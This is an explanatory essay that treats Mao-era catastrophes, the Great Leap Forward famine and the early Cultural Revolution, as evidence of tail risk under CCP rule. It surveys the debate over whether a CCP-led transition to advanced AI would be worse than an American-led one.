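# Mao-era catastrophes as evidence of ideologically driven tail risk under Chinese Communist Party rule

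## The argument and the background it needs

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has ruled mainland China since 1949. Under Mao Zedong, who led the party until his death in 1976, the country went through two disasters. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of 1958 to 1962 to rapidly industrialise and collectivise China, ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966 against officials of his own party and supposed class enemies, killed more than a million. China has had no disaster of comparable size since.

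In recent years these events have also entered the debate about artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. If such a system did what its owner wanted, a great deal would depend on who owned it, and some writers see Mao's record as a reason to fear ownership by the CCP. They can worry about a small chance of something terrible, and whether AI would increase that chance, even if they think another famine unlikely.

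### China from 1949 to 2026

The party won a civil war and proclaimed the People's Republic of China on 1 October 1949. During the 1950s it brought farmland, industry and trade into collective or state hands, and in 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, from which the leadership retreated in the early 1960s. The Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and ended with Mao's death in September 1976 and the arrest of his closest radical allies a month later. In late 1978 Deng Xiaoping and others turned the party towards markets and more regular procedures, beginning what historians call the reform era. A new state constitution in 1982 limited the president to two terms. In 1989 the army crushed mass protests in Beijing and killed at least hundreds of people, though market reform soon resumed. Jiang Zemin became party leader that year, followed by Hu Jintao in 2002 and Xi Jinping in 2012. The legislature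 abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and Xi took a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023. The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. As of April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, Xi had not indicated whether he would seek a fourth term.

### Who holds power in the party, the state and the army

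The Chinese Communist Party stands above China's ministries, legislature and president. According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the party decides policy, the state implements it, and the military defends the party and the country. The same arrangement holds at every level down to small towns. A provincial party secretary outranks the governor, and a city's party secretary outranks its mayor.

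The party has about 100 million members, roughly 7 per cent of the population. Its Central Committee has 205 members and meets at least once a year. A subset of them forms the Politburo, which had 23 members in April 2026, all men. Seven of those 23 make up the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. Xi heads the party as General Secretary. Two party organs are important to anyone in that position: the Organization Department, which assigns people to posts across the party and the government, and the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which investigates members for corruption and other breaches of "discipline". According to Asia Society, Xi has consolidated his power partly through his ability to install loyal supporters in the posts to which he must delegate.

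On the state side, the premier runs the cabinet, called the State Council, and supervises the bureaucracy. Li Qiang, the premier in April 2026, was also the second-ranking man in the party. The National People's Congress, a legislature of nearly 3,000 delegates, passes laws and appoints the top government leaders, but the party draws up the candidate lists from which all its delegates come. Foreigners usually know Xi as president, but that office carries limited responsibilities, and his power comes from his party posts.

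The People's Liberation Army formally serves the party, not the country. It takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, a party body that Xi has chaired since 2012. From 2023 he purged so many senior officers that by late April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, only one uniformed officer was still actively serving under him on the commission.

Most of these bodies also existed under Mao, so their existence doesn't show how much one leader can do alone. That depends on whether the people around him can refuse, delay or replace him. Political scientists call it collective leadership when a small group at the top can check one another, and personalist rule when one leader controls appointments and policy himself. The institutional constraints that matter here are the rules, bodies or settled practices that make it difficult or impossible for a leader to act alone.

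### What a tail risk is

A tail risk is a small probability of an outcome far worse than the usual range. The name comes from the thin far end of a probability curve. Such an outcome can account for most of the average loss even though it almost never happens.

Suppose that regime A causes 100,000 deaths every decade. Regime B causes none at all in 99 decades out of 100, and 30 million in the remaining one. B's average is then

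0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 30,000,000 = 300,000 deaths per decade,

three times the average for A. Yet anyone who compared the two in an ordinary decade would choose B, and would be right about that decade. If each decade is an independent draw, a person who lived under B for a whole century would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the catastrophe. It would take nearly 700 years for the odds of having seen one to become even.

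The comparison depends heavily on B's chance of catastrophe. B does worse than A on average only if that chance is above 1 in 300 per decade. At 1 in 1,000, B averages 30,000 deaths a decade and is much better than A. But four quiet decades would hardly help an observer tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000, since such a run has a 96 per cent chance of occurring under the first and a 99.6 per cent chance under the second. Because the count of quiet years carries little information, people who argue about tail risks spend a lot of time on what mechanism produced the disaster and whether it is still there.

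Deaths from mass violence do seem to be concentrated in a few events. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues (2026) list 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68 per cent. They count intentional mass killing and leave out famines they class as accidental, so their tally is evidence about atrocities more than about policy disasters.

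### The argument in five premises

Writers who appeal to Mao's record seldom set out every step. Put in order, the steps are these:

1. CCP rule under Mao produced catastrophes of extreme size.
2. Ideology joined to unchecked power was a main cause of them.
3. The constraints that the party built after 1976 lowered the danger.
4. AI could let a leader remove what is left of those constraints.
5. A transition to advanced AI led by the CCP therefore carries a larger chance of extreme harm than the alternatives.

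The second premise connects the past to the present. Drought or war can cause a famine in a poor country, and such a famine would be little evidence about its government sixty years later. But if the deaths happened because a leader nobody could stop held a doctrine nobody could safely contradict, the same combination might kill again in a quite different way.

According to the third premise, the decades after Mao went so differently because the party's leaders could check one another. If that is right, the party stays safer only as long as those checks last, so the premise favours the party less than it first appears to. Someone who thinks the party itself changed, in its beliefs and in the kind of people it promotes, can accept the first two premises and still see no great danger in the fourth.

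AI enters at that fourth step, and it could also make the harm last longer. Mao died, and his successors changed course. A leader with sufficiently capable AI might achieve lock-in, in which a state of affairs, such as the ruler's values or power, can no longer be reversed. The harm would then have no natural end, and the 30 million in the invented example could be too small a figure for the bad decade.

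The fifth premise is actually a conclusion, and it does not follow from the other four alone. It is comparative, so it requires an estimate of how badly things might go if the United States led, if the two countries were equally advanced, or if nobody built such systems for a long time. It also assumes that whoever builds advanced AI will be able to direct it. Such AI is usually called intent-aligned, meaning that it does what its principal wants, whether or not those wants are good. If nobody can align advanced AI, the builder's politics will matter mainly by affecting how much care the builder takes before switching the system on.

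### Who holds which position

Hardly anyone in this debate denies the first premise, but people disagree about what it predicts. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have argued about whether an American lead in AI is preferable to a Chinese one or whether that belief is patriotism in disguise. Some of them hold that the United States has done nothing at home comparable to the Great Leap Forward, except perhaps slavery. Others answer that the Leap was a well-intentioned mistake, and that governments make fewer such mistakes as their understanding grows. One reply is that a government that once did vast harm by accident has shown that it may do so again. Several participants think the comparison is lopsided because it leaves out the coups and massacres that the United States supported abroad.

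In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, Tomás B. (2025) asked for a justification of the title's assumption, which he took to be an unexamined axiom. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a human across the board; USG is the US government.) He wrote as a citizen of neither country. In the discussion that followed, he granted that the CCP had committed far larger crimes against its own people within living memory, but added that it was now "a very different organization than it was at its worst". He therefore accepts the argument's first premise but disputes its third.

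Althaus and colleagues partly agree with him. They place Mao's regime among the worst products of ideological fanaticism, which they define as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and readiness to use any means. But they judge that the CCP long ago replaced that fanaticism with pragmatic technocracy, and they regard only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies today. Their general concern still supports the later premises, because they think the worst futures may come more from intent-aligned AI in the hands of fanatics than from AI that escapes control. Whether this applies to China depends on who leads it and how firmly others can restrain that leader.

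Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defends the fourth and fifth premises on contemporary grounds in *2028* (May 2026). It argues that authoritarian rulers have always depended on human enforcers for surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may end that dependence. Its main example is Xinjiang, in north-west China, where security agencies use facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications against ethnic minorities. To secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies, Anthropic asks for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China and for action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has a commercial stake in both measures because they would hold back Chinese laboratories that compete with it. This does not refute the argument, but it gives readers reason to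 look for support from people who would gain nothing by it.

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that the same power that frees a ruler from his enforcers might also remove his wish to repress. It argues that Xi put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a person who controlled a technological singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond prediction. Oscar Delaney (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, considers a similar idea but is less sure of it, because authoritarian governments have rarely loosened control even when firmly entrenched. The argument also applies only to repression driven by fear, and a ruler may do great harm out of conviction or through a mistake that no one dares to point out.

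Delaney prefers an American lead but gives Mao's record little weight. He expects average welfare in a CCP-led future to be fairly high, and thinks an economy planned by superintelligence would probably avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. He favours America because he believes a liberal, pluralistic society is more likely to keep improving its moral ideas, so a CCP-led future would be tolerable but miss most of what was possible. He also expects a Chinese lead to mean less work on keeping AI under control. Wei Dai, replying to him, was torn and perhaps slightly favoured the CCP-dominated future, despite a family history with the party. Dai pointed out that belief in eternal divine punishment is far more common in the West, and called both futures incredibly risky if the transition to advanced AI comes soon.

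Another objection concerns who would suffer. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Arjun Panickssery complains that American warnings conflate several distinct fears: that China would overthrow other governments, that its wealth and prestige would lead other countries to copy its system, and that AI would make the CCP itself impossible to overthrow. Panickssery finds the first fear unfounded. He writes that China has never attacked a country it does not border and that it has one military base abroad, while the United States has more than 700. He concedes that a European in 1895 could have said something equally reassuring about the Americans. But both of Mao's catastrophes harmed people inside China, so one can agree with Panickssery about invasion and still think the fifth premise is true for the 1.4 billion people the party governs.

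The most direct challenge to that premise is that the party's preoccupation with power could be an advantage. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026), another LessWrong post, starts from the possibility that AI will escape human control. A regime determined to keep its hold would see a superintelligent system as a rival, and might stop a dangerous project sooner than Washington would. The post cites China's refusal of advanced American chips, after the United States lifted a ban on their sale, as a sign that Beijing will accept slower progress for other goals. Its author is not confident in the argument, because officials in authoritarian states often ignore or bury problems, as at Chernobyl, when the person who reports one is treated as the troublemaker.

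How much this matters in practice depends on the alternatives. Erich Grunewald, answering Tomás B., thought that the United States had more checks on anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI, and that a Chinese project would be more secretive about its failures. But he doubted that anyone often faces a plain choice between American and Chinese AGI. He suggested that the realistic choice is closer to one between a Chinese system 6 to 12 months behind an American one and a Chinese system 3 to 6 months behind.

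## The Great Leap Forward famine

The famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other in history. It came in peacetime, after harvests had grown almost every year since 1949. Most of the dead were villagers, in a country where four people in five worked on the land. Droughts and floods made the famine worse, but the larger causes were how the party organised farm work, how much grain it took, and how it treated people who reported that the plan was failing.

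### From the communes to hunger

In the mid-1950s most peasants farmed in cooperatives of 20 to 200 households, and a family could in principle withdraw. In 1958 the party merged the cooperatives into people's communes and made membership compulsory. *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2019) reports 24,000 communes by the end of that year, with an average of 5,000 households each. The commune owned the land, stored the harvest and no longer paid people for the work they did. Everyone ate free in communal kitchens.

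Peasants no longer gained anything by working harder, and families could not keep their own grain for the lean months before the next harvest because the party had banned private stores. Survivors remembered that the communal kitchens served large meals and then suddenly ran out of food. This waste probably caused less of the famine than some economists claim. Serious hunger did not reach the well-studied village of Da Fo until 1960, and kitchen attendance does little to explain the deaths in Anhui and Jiangxi provinces.

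Mao also wanted steel. Local officials ordered millions of peasants away from the fields to make iron, much of it too weak for commercial use, or to dig canals and build dams. In some places crops rotted because nobody was left to harvest them. The party imposed farming methods that lowered yields, such as planting seedlings so densely that they choked one another, and had people kill sparrows, which ate crop pests. The harvest fell by 15 per cent in 1959, and in 1960 and 1961 it was about 70 per cent of its 1958 level. Kasahara and Li attribute a large part of the decline to farmers sowing less grain.

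Farmers sowed less grain partly because planners believed that China had more than enough. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) describes how, from 1958, the central government gave most counties a grain yield target based on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. Local officials competed to announce record harvests, which they called "satellites", and the party's newspaper printed hundreds of articles celebrating them. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites estimates that officials overstated national output by 88 per cent in 1958 and 59 per cent in 1959. For 1958, that meant reporting a harvest of about 200 million tons as about 375 million. Planners moved land from grain to cotton and sugar cane. Beijing expected its granaries to hold 25 million tons in 1960, but they held little more than 6 million.

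These reports also determined how much grain villages owed. The state bought grain from the countryside under compulsory fixed quotas, a system known as grain procurement, and local officials had to deliver 80 to 90 per cent of the surplus above local needs. An official who had announced a record harvest therefore had to find most of the imaginary surplus. The state collected 46 million tons in 1957, 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959, when the harvest was already failing. Officials who missed their quotas accused peasants of hiding grain. They ransacked houses, detained heads of households and withheld rations.

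Some of this grain went abroad. Net exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 2.6 million in 1958 and 4.1 million in 1959, and were still 2.8 million in 1960. They paid for industrial equipment and helped repay Soviet loans. After Moscow withdrew its advisers in June 1960, the Politburo decided to repay the loans in five years instead of sixteen, but exports had peaked the year before, so the quarrel cannot explain the peak. Kasahara and Li calculate that the grain exported over the three years could have fed 17 million people for the whole period with enough calories for heavy labour, or 39 million with only enough to stay alive.

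China's government barred peasants from moving to the cities, or even to another rural district, so they could not walk to where there was food, as people do in many famines. They had to live on whatever their commune had left. The government supplied grain to the cities first, and urban rations seldom fell below subsistence. In Xinyang, Henan province, people starved at the doors of grain warehouses, according to the journalist Yang Jisheng, while local officials worried about meeting their deliveries.

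### Lushan and the winter that followed

By early 1959 China's leaders knew that the Leap had gone wrong in places, and they ordered limits on some of its policies. When party leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan in July, Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and a veteran commander, wrote Mao a private letter about the Leap's failures. Mao had it copied and distributed, and treated it as an attack on the party's line. He made the other leaders take sides, and Peng lost his post as defence minister.

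He was the only high-level leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Many of his colleagues did not believe that harvests had fallen. Others argued that if harvests had fallen, local officials must be enforcing collective farming too loosely, so evidence of hunger became a reason to enforce it more strictly. The top leaders also had little opportunity to reconsider together, since Mao had cut the meetings of the Politburo Standing Committee from two a week to six a year.

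Officials further down the party then learned the same lesson from a campaign against "right deviation". In Anhui, a deputy governor named Zhang Kaifan had heard rumours of famine and disagreed with the province's leader, Zeng Xisheng, an enthusiast for the Leap. Zeng reported him to Mao, who declared him a member of Peng's "anti-Party military clique", and Zhang lost his post. Anhui's registered death rate reached 68.6 per thousand in 1960, more than five times its 1958 level. In neighbouring Jiangxi, leaders quietly avoided carrying out parts of the programme, and far fewer people died. A reporter for the state news agency later told Yang Jisheng that he had seen one corpse after another from a bus near Xinyang but had written nothing because he had seen what happened to people who told the truth.

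The timing made the campaign especially deadly. The state collected grain in October and November, a few months after Lushan, and in 1959 it took 12 million tons more than in 1958 from a smaller harvest. Villages ran out of grain early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Nobody can say how many people would have lived if Mao had listened to Peng, but Meng and colleagues think the leaders could have reduced the deaths by lowering procurement in autumn 1959. In the counties that He and Wu studied, the average death rate was 18 per thousand in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in ordinary years. Many of the deaths therefore came after the party had silenced Peng, its most senior critic, although people were already starving when he spoke.

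### The retreat of 1960 to 1962

The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960. It sent people who had recently moved to the cities back to their villages to farm, cut urban rations, and let households store and cook their own food again. Peasants could plant strips of sweet potatoes for themselves, and officials sometimes ignored black-market trade. The harvest still fell again that year because people were too weak to work properly and had eaten the seed.

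In 1961 the state sent large amounts of grain into the countryside. China, previously a net exporter of grain, imported 4.4 million tons more than it exported. The party returned farm management to smaller cooperatives, abolished the communal kitchens, restored rewards for work and reopened rural markets. Early in 1962 Liu Shaoqi, then China's president, told a conference of seven thousand officials that natural disasters accounted for 30 per cent of the famine and human error for 70 per cent. Death rates returned to normal that year, though grain output did not regain its earlier level until 1966. State procurement fell from nearly 30 per cent of the harvest in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965.

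Mao withdrew from day-to-day policy for a time but remained party leader, and he took revenge on his critics a few years later. The government publicly blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and it organised a campaign that let peasants punish the officials. It called the famine the "Three Years of Natural Disasters" until 1981, when the party attributed it mainly to the mistakes of the Leap and the campaign that followed Lushan.

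### Why the best farmland starved

The usual account of the famine, in which the state took too much grain from a failing harvest, does not explain who was left without food. A fixed quota can do the most harm where the land is most productive. Suppose two regions have equal populations, but one grows more grain, and everyone needs 150 kg a year. The state expects a good harvest in both and sets quotas in advance that would leave each person exactly enough. If both harvests then fall a fifth short, the more productive region loses more grain per person, and because its quota is fixed, the whole loss comes out of what its people have to eat.

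| Kilograms per person | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 160 |
| Left to eat | 90 | 110 |
| Quota that would have left 150 | 90 | 10 |

Region A grows 50% more per head than region B but ends up with less to eat. The same percentage drop in harvest is 60 kg a head in A and 40 kg in B, and because the quotas stay fixed, the whole loss comes out of what people eat. The two regions together still harvest an average of 200 kg a head, which is enough. The state could feed everyone by halving its total procurement, taking 90 kg a head from A and 10 kg from B and leaving 150 kg in each. Halving each region's quota would instead leave A with 165 kg and B with 135 kg. To set the right quotas, the state would have to know what each region had actually grown.

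Meng and colleagues give a similar example that includes a city. In the bad year, the more productive farming region has less food than it needs, the less productive region has slightly more than it needs, and people in the city eat the same amount as in every other year.

They argue that this is roughly what happened in China. Officials set quotas from past harvests plus an estimate of growth. Establishing what a place had really produced often took more than a year, so the most recent reliable figures were typically two years old. This differs somewhat from the account in which inflated reports directly pushed up the quotas. Both explanations can be true, since exaggeration also raises the state's expectations, but a rigid quota could starve people even if officials reported harvests honestly.

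Their main data cover 19 provinces with 77 per cent of China's population and about 87 per cent of the famine deaths. They calculate that after procurement in 1959, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they consider necessary to prevent mass deaths. If so, deaths on that scale would require food to have been distributed very unequally.

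The researchers could not rely on the false harvest reports to find out where people died, so they estimated grain production during the Leap. They based the estimates on how rainfall, temperature, soil, land area and rural population had affected production in the years before and after. In normal years, provinces that grew more grain per head had neither more nor fewer deaths than others. During the famine they had more, with 10 per cent higher production associated with a little over 1 per cent more deaths. The relationship also appeared across 511 counties when the researchers used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth. Counties with good conditions for growing grain had unusually few survivors born in the famine years.

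The last step was to estimate how many deaths the rigid quotas had caused. For each province and year from 1954 to 1964, Meng and colleagues calculated a production gap:

production gap = expected harvest per person − actual harvest per person.

The researchers estimated each province's expected harvest by taking the harvest from two years earlier and increasing it at the province's recent rate of growth. Death rates were roughly flat where the actual harvest met or exceeded the expected one, and tended to rise as the shortfall grew. The researchers compared the deaths their statistical model predicted from the actual gaps between expected and actual harvests with the deaths it predicted if every gap had been zero. The difference was between 32 and 43 per cent of the famine's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected under normal mortality. That share includes deaths caused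 by late relief, which the researchers could not separate from deaths caused by taking too much grain.

The claim that there was plenty of food on average is less secure than the finding about productive regions. It relies on counting all the grain left in the villages as food, although farmers had to keep some as seed. County records give lower figures. Kasahara and Li find that the average county retained about 1,770 calories per person per day during the Leap, and He and Wu find that average retention during the famine fell below 165 kg per person a year, or about 1,600 calories a day. With averages that low, many people could starve even if the state did not distribute grain very unequally.

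### How much each cause contributed

Kasahara and Li also question whether 19 provinces are enough to separate one cause from another. They gathered death rates for 1,803 rural counties, and harvest and procurement figures for most of them, so they could compare counties within the same province in the same year. This comparison removes the influence of a provincial leader who was unusually radical across his whole province.

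They focused mainly on exports. China sold mostly rice and soybeans abroad, so counties that grew those crops were more exposed to a rise in exports than counties that grew wheat. They measured each county's exposure by its share of the national output of each crop, multiplied by the country's exports of that crop and divided by the county's total harvest. Because exports might respond to local conditions, they used weather and soil to predict what each county grew, and world prices to predict what China exported. Counties with greater exposure had more deaths. The effect was stronger in counties far from railways and in those with few party members, probably because provincial governments found it harder to check whether these counties were really short of food.

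They then asked how many fewer excess deaths there would have been in 1960 if one factor at a time had been the same in 1959 as in 1957.

| Held at its 1957 level | Reduction in 1960 excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest taken by the state | 61% |
| Size of the harvest | 45% |
| Rules linking quotas to past and current harvests | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
| Weather | 10% |

The percentages add up to far more than 100 because the causes overlap. Exports contributed to the higher procurement, for example, and bad weather contributed to the smaller harvest. Death rates also rise steeply once food falls below a certain level, so removing any one cause would have saved many people who died from several causes combined. Kasahara and Li conclude that no single factor dominates. Even with exports unchanged, excess deaths would have been 6 per cent lower if the state had exempted the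 hungriest fifth of counties from supplying export grain and taken it from the others.

Kasahara and Li's figure of 10 per cent for the weather is lower than some. The economist Daniel Houser and two colleagues attribute 31 per cent of deaths to natural disasters, close to Liu Shaoqi's verdict in 1962. Even by that estimate, policy was responsible for most of the deaths. Kasahara and Li also find that quotas responded much less to actual harvests during the Leap than before or after it. Mao's campaign had made a clumsy system considerably more rigid. Poor roads and slow statistics cannot explain that change on their own, because China had both throughout the 1950s.

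### Ambition and fear among officials

Some officials took much more grain from hungry villages than others did, and the best-known explanation is ambition. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces by whether their leaders were full or alternate members of the party's Central Committee. An alternate could hope for promotion to full membership, which brought much greater status and privileges. A full member had little left to gain, because the next step was the Politburo. It had only about 20 members, most of them founders of the party or veterans of its guerrilla years, and was very hard for anyone else to join, as Farley (2011) explains in *Displays of Loyalty* when summarising Kung and Chen's argument.

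Kung and Chen reported that provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Central Committee took more grain, as would be expected if ambition mattered. Excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher in their provinces, and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per thousand, or some 33,000 additional deaths a year in a province of 30 million people. Kung and Chen attributed 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate to political rank alone, in contrast to the usual explanations based on ideology or leaders' personalities.

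That figure is no longer safe to use. The *Expression of Concern* (2023) from the American Political Science Review, which published the article, warns that the article may contain errors that "make the core findings unreliable". It mentions inaccurate descriptions of some of the statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating indicators. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable, so nobody can rerun the analysis on them. The editors referred readers to two 2014 articles that examine the errors, one by the political scientist Dali Yang and two colleagues and the other by Kung.

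Kung's follow-up, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compares leaders who narrowly gained full membership with those who narrowly missed it. These men should otherwise be fairly similar, so the effect of rank is easier to isolate. The difference in grain procurement between them was three times as large as the difference between all alternates and all full members. Kung suggests that this is why Mao promoted a few radical, lower-ranked men shortly before the Leap, as an example to colleagues with less to gain. The result supports the original idea, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so the comparison must depend on very few people. It is reasonable to think that ambition made some officials more ruthless, but the evidence is too thin to attach a percentage to the effect.

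Officials were also afraid. In 1957 Mao had invited criticism of the party and then punished those who offered it in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. The party labelled nearly half a million people as rightists, many of them local officials. Criticising grain procurement was one of the main grounds for the accusation. The researchers He and Wu reasoned that officials who survived the purge would try to prove their loyalty by doing too much, and they tested this with records of purge victims from 1,389 counties.

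Before the Leap, counties with many purge victims and counties with few had followed similar trends. During it, officials in the heavily purged counties exaggerated harvests more often and took more grain. He and Wu compare a county with 55 purge victims to one with 226, the 25th and 75th percentiles of their sample. The second was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with under 165 kg of grain per person, and its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand instead of 26. As a further check, they compare counties that the party's army captured slightly earlier in the civil war with counties it captured slightly later. The later ones had more purge victims and more famine deaths.

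Two deaths per thousand is a modest difference, given that the famine death rate was more than double the normal rate. But a comparison between counties can detect only the effects of what varied between them. If the purge of 1957 and Peng's fall in 1959 frightened officials everywhere, the deaths caused by that shared fear are missing from the estimate. The same limit applies to Meng and colleagues' finding that differences in political zeal between provinces explained very little of where people died. Zeal could still explain much of why the famine happened, and ambitious and frightened officials were both trying to show enthusiasm for the same doctrine.

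### How many people died

Published estimates of excess deaths range from about 3.5 million to 55 million. The official death rate rose from 12 per thousand in 1958 to 25.4 in 1960, which in a population of about 660 million is nearly 9 million additional deaths in one year. Registration was incomplete, however, and if clerks missed a quarter of all deaths in both years, the true increase was closer to 12 million.

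Demographers try to correct for this by using surveys in which women listed the children they had borne. From these they work out how many people should have been alive at the next census and compare that with the census count. The gap gives total deaths, registered or not, from which they subtract the number expected in normal times. Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated about 30 million excess deaths this way in 1984, and Judith Banister reached the same figure in 1987. Ansley Coale estimated 27 million, though a former head of China's statistics bureau later argued that Coale had made an error and should have got 22 million. Peng Xizhe, using records from 14 provinces, estimated 23 million. Coale's earlier figure of 16.5 million is often quoted as the low end of the range.

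These researchers disagree about how many deaths the registers missed and what death rate to treat as normal. Death rates had been falling during the 1950s, so assuming that they would have kept falling gives more excess deaths than using the average of the years before the famine. Confusion also arises because some writers combine the deaths with the 30 to 33 million births that the famine prevented or delayed to get a total population loss.

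The historian Cao Shuji built an estimate of 32.5 million deaths from gazetteers, the local histories that Chinese counties compile, using data that covered 1,050 present-day counties. Gazetteers contain local detail that national totals omit, but their compilers also relied on official records, and a national total based on them requires estimates for the places they do not cover.

The highest well-known figures come from writers who worked in party archives. Yang Jisheng, a journalist with the state news agency, collected documents from across the country for his book *Tombstone* and estimated 36 million deaths, drawing partly on Cao and other researchers. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks the fertility surveys suggest a total perhaps ten million lower. In *Mao's Great Famine*, Frank Dikötter put the number at 45 million or more, of whom he thought at least 2.5 million were beaten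 or tortured to death. Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter gives many figures without discussing their reliability, and the sociologist Andrew Walder objected that population data by age do not support so high a total. Archives are much better evidence of how people died than of how many died, because the documents that describe the worst events do not come from typical places. The highest estimate, 55 million, by the historian Yu Xiguang, also rests on documents rather than a demographic reconstruction.

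At the other extreme, the mathematician Sun Jingxian estimates 3.66 million deaths. He attributes much of the apparent population loss to registration errors, arguing that millions of peasants who moved to the cities in the late 1950s appeared in the registers twice and that many others dropped out of them when the government sent people back. The political economist Yang Songlin reaches a similar figure. Cheng Enfu and Zhan Zhihua, both professors of Marxism, estimate about 5 million, arguing that about 8 million deaths from 1953 to 1957 entered the records only during the famine years.

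The registers had such faults, but these do not fit the pattern of deaths well. Kasahara and Li count 15.74 million excess deaths in their sample of rural counties alone. A tenth of the counties account for 52 per cent of those deaths, and in the worst of them one person in five died in 1960. Sun could reply that late registration inflated this count too, but it would have had to do so very unevenly to produce that pattern. The 1990 census provides evidence that does not depend on the old registers. Meng and colleagues found fewer people born between 1954 and 1958 than the long-term trend would predict, which suggests that many small children died in the famine. Hong Zhenkuai, a Chinese historian, has accused Sun of outright falsehood.

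Most demographers' estimates of the death toll fall between about 16.5 and 30 million, the range Kasahara and Li give from careful studies of the population data. Many Chinese scholars use the upper figure. Even the lower figure is about two and a half times 6.5 million, the upper estimate that Meng and colleagues cite for the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933. That famine also followed heavy grain procurement under central planning.

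## The Cultural Revolution

The party hierarchy had carried the Great Leap Forward into every village. In 1966 Mao set out to break that hierarchy, and within a year local government had collapsed across most of China. Ramzy (2016), in *China's Cultural Revolution, Explained*, treats the movement as fundamentally elite politics, in which Mao set radical young people against the party hierarchy to reassert control.

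After the famine, Mao was still party chairman, but Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping ran the country day to day. Most senior officials were content to work with them. To get rid of Liu and Deng, Mao needed help from people who did not take orders from the party's offices in Beijing.

### How the leadership gave way

Mao first found support in the army. Lin Biao, who became defence minister after Peng Dehuai was purged at Lushan, made soldiers study Mao's sayings, and in 1964 the army began printing them in the pocket edition known abroad as the Little Red Book. This personality cult gave Mao an authority with ordinary people that did not depend on his colleagues' support. *Mao's "Cultural Revolution"* (1967), a history written during the events by the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, dates his counter-attack from September 1962. By mid-1964 he was saying publicly that China urgently needed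 revolutionary successors, by which he meant people he could trust to carry out his will.

The open attack began with a play by Wu Han, a historian and deputy mayor of Beijing, about an honest official whom an emperor dismissed. Mao took it as a defence of Peng Dehuai. Beijing's party leader, Peng Zhen (no relation), headed the Group of Five, a committee in charge of cultural criticism. In February 1966 he produced a report recommending that critics discuss the play's academic side as well as its politics, and proceed with caution. The leadership approved the report for distribution.

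Three months later, the CCP Central Committee's *Circular of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (1966), usually called the May 16 notification, withdrew it and dissolved the group. The procedural charges were that Peng Zhen had consulted nobody in his own group, asked no local committee for its opinion and failed to get Mao's approval. Other charges left him no possible defence, because the circular condemns the slogan that everyone is equal before the truth, on the ground that there can be no equality between the proletariat and its enemies. It ends with a warning that counter-revolutionaries had entered the party, the government and the army, and that some were being trained as successors, "persons like Khrushchev, for example, who are still nestling beside us".

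Mao followed the party's procedure in getting this circular approved, and the procedure did not slow him down. Liu Shaoqi chaired the meeting that approved it, and Mao stayed away. The same meeting condemned Peng Zhen and three other senior men, who had run the army's general staff, the propaganda department and the office that handled the Central Committee's papers. According to ChinaFile's *China's Great Terror*, an essay on Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals's history of the period, many senior figures found the charges "literally incomprehensible". They approved them anyway, since anyone who defended the accused risked the same charge, and the circular warned of someone like Khrushchev without naming him.

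The circular also created a new Cultural Revolution group, formally under the Politburo Standing Committee. Mao's former secretary, Chen Boda, led it, and Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, was a deputy. In practice the group answered to Mao and served as his own headquarters.

### Students and the police

In June and July, Liu and Deng sent work teams into universities to keep the movement under party control, but Mao withdrew them. In August he got the CCP Central Committee to adopt the *Decision of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (1966), known as the Sixteen Points. It made officials "taking the capitalist road" the main target and told party committees to trust the masses and not to fear disturbances. At the meeting that adopted it, Liu dropped from second to eighth place in the leadership, and Lin Biao took second.

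Some of the Sixteen Points were apparent safeguards. People were to settle debates by reasoning, without force, and to protect those with minority views, because the minority is sometimes right. Nobody was to incite students against one another. But the decision also barred any action against students over problems that arose in the movement, except where there was clear evidence of crimes such as murder or arson. Somebody had to enforce even that exception, and *Rebellion of the Cadres* (Walder, 2016) explains that in late August Beijing forbade the army and the police to interfere with rebel activities.

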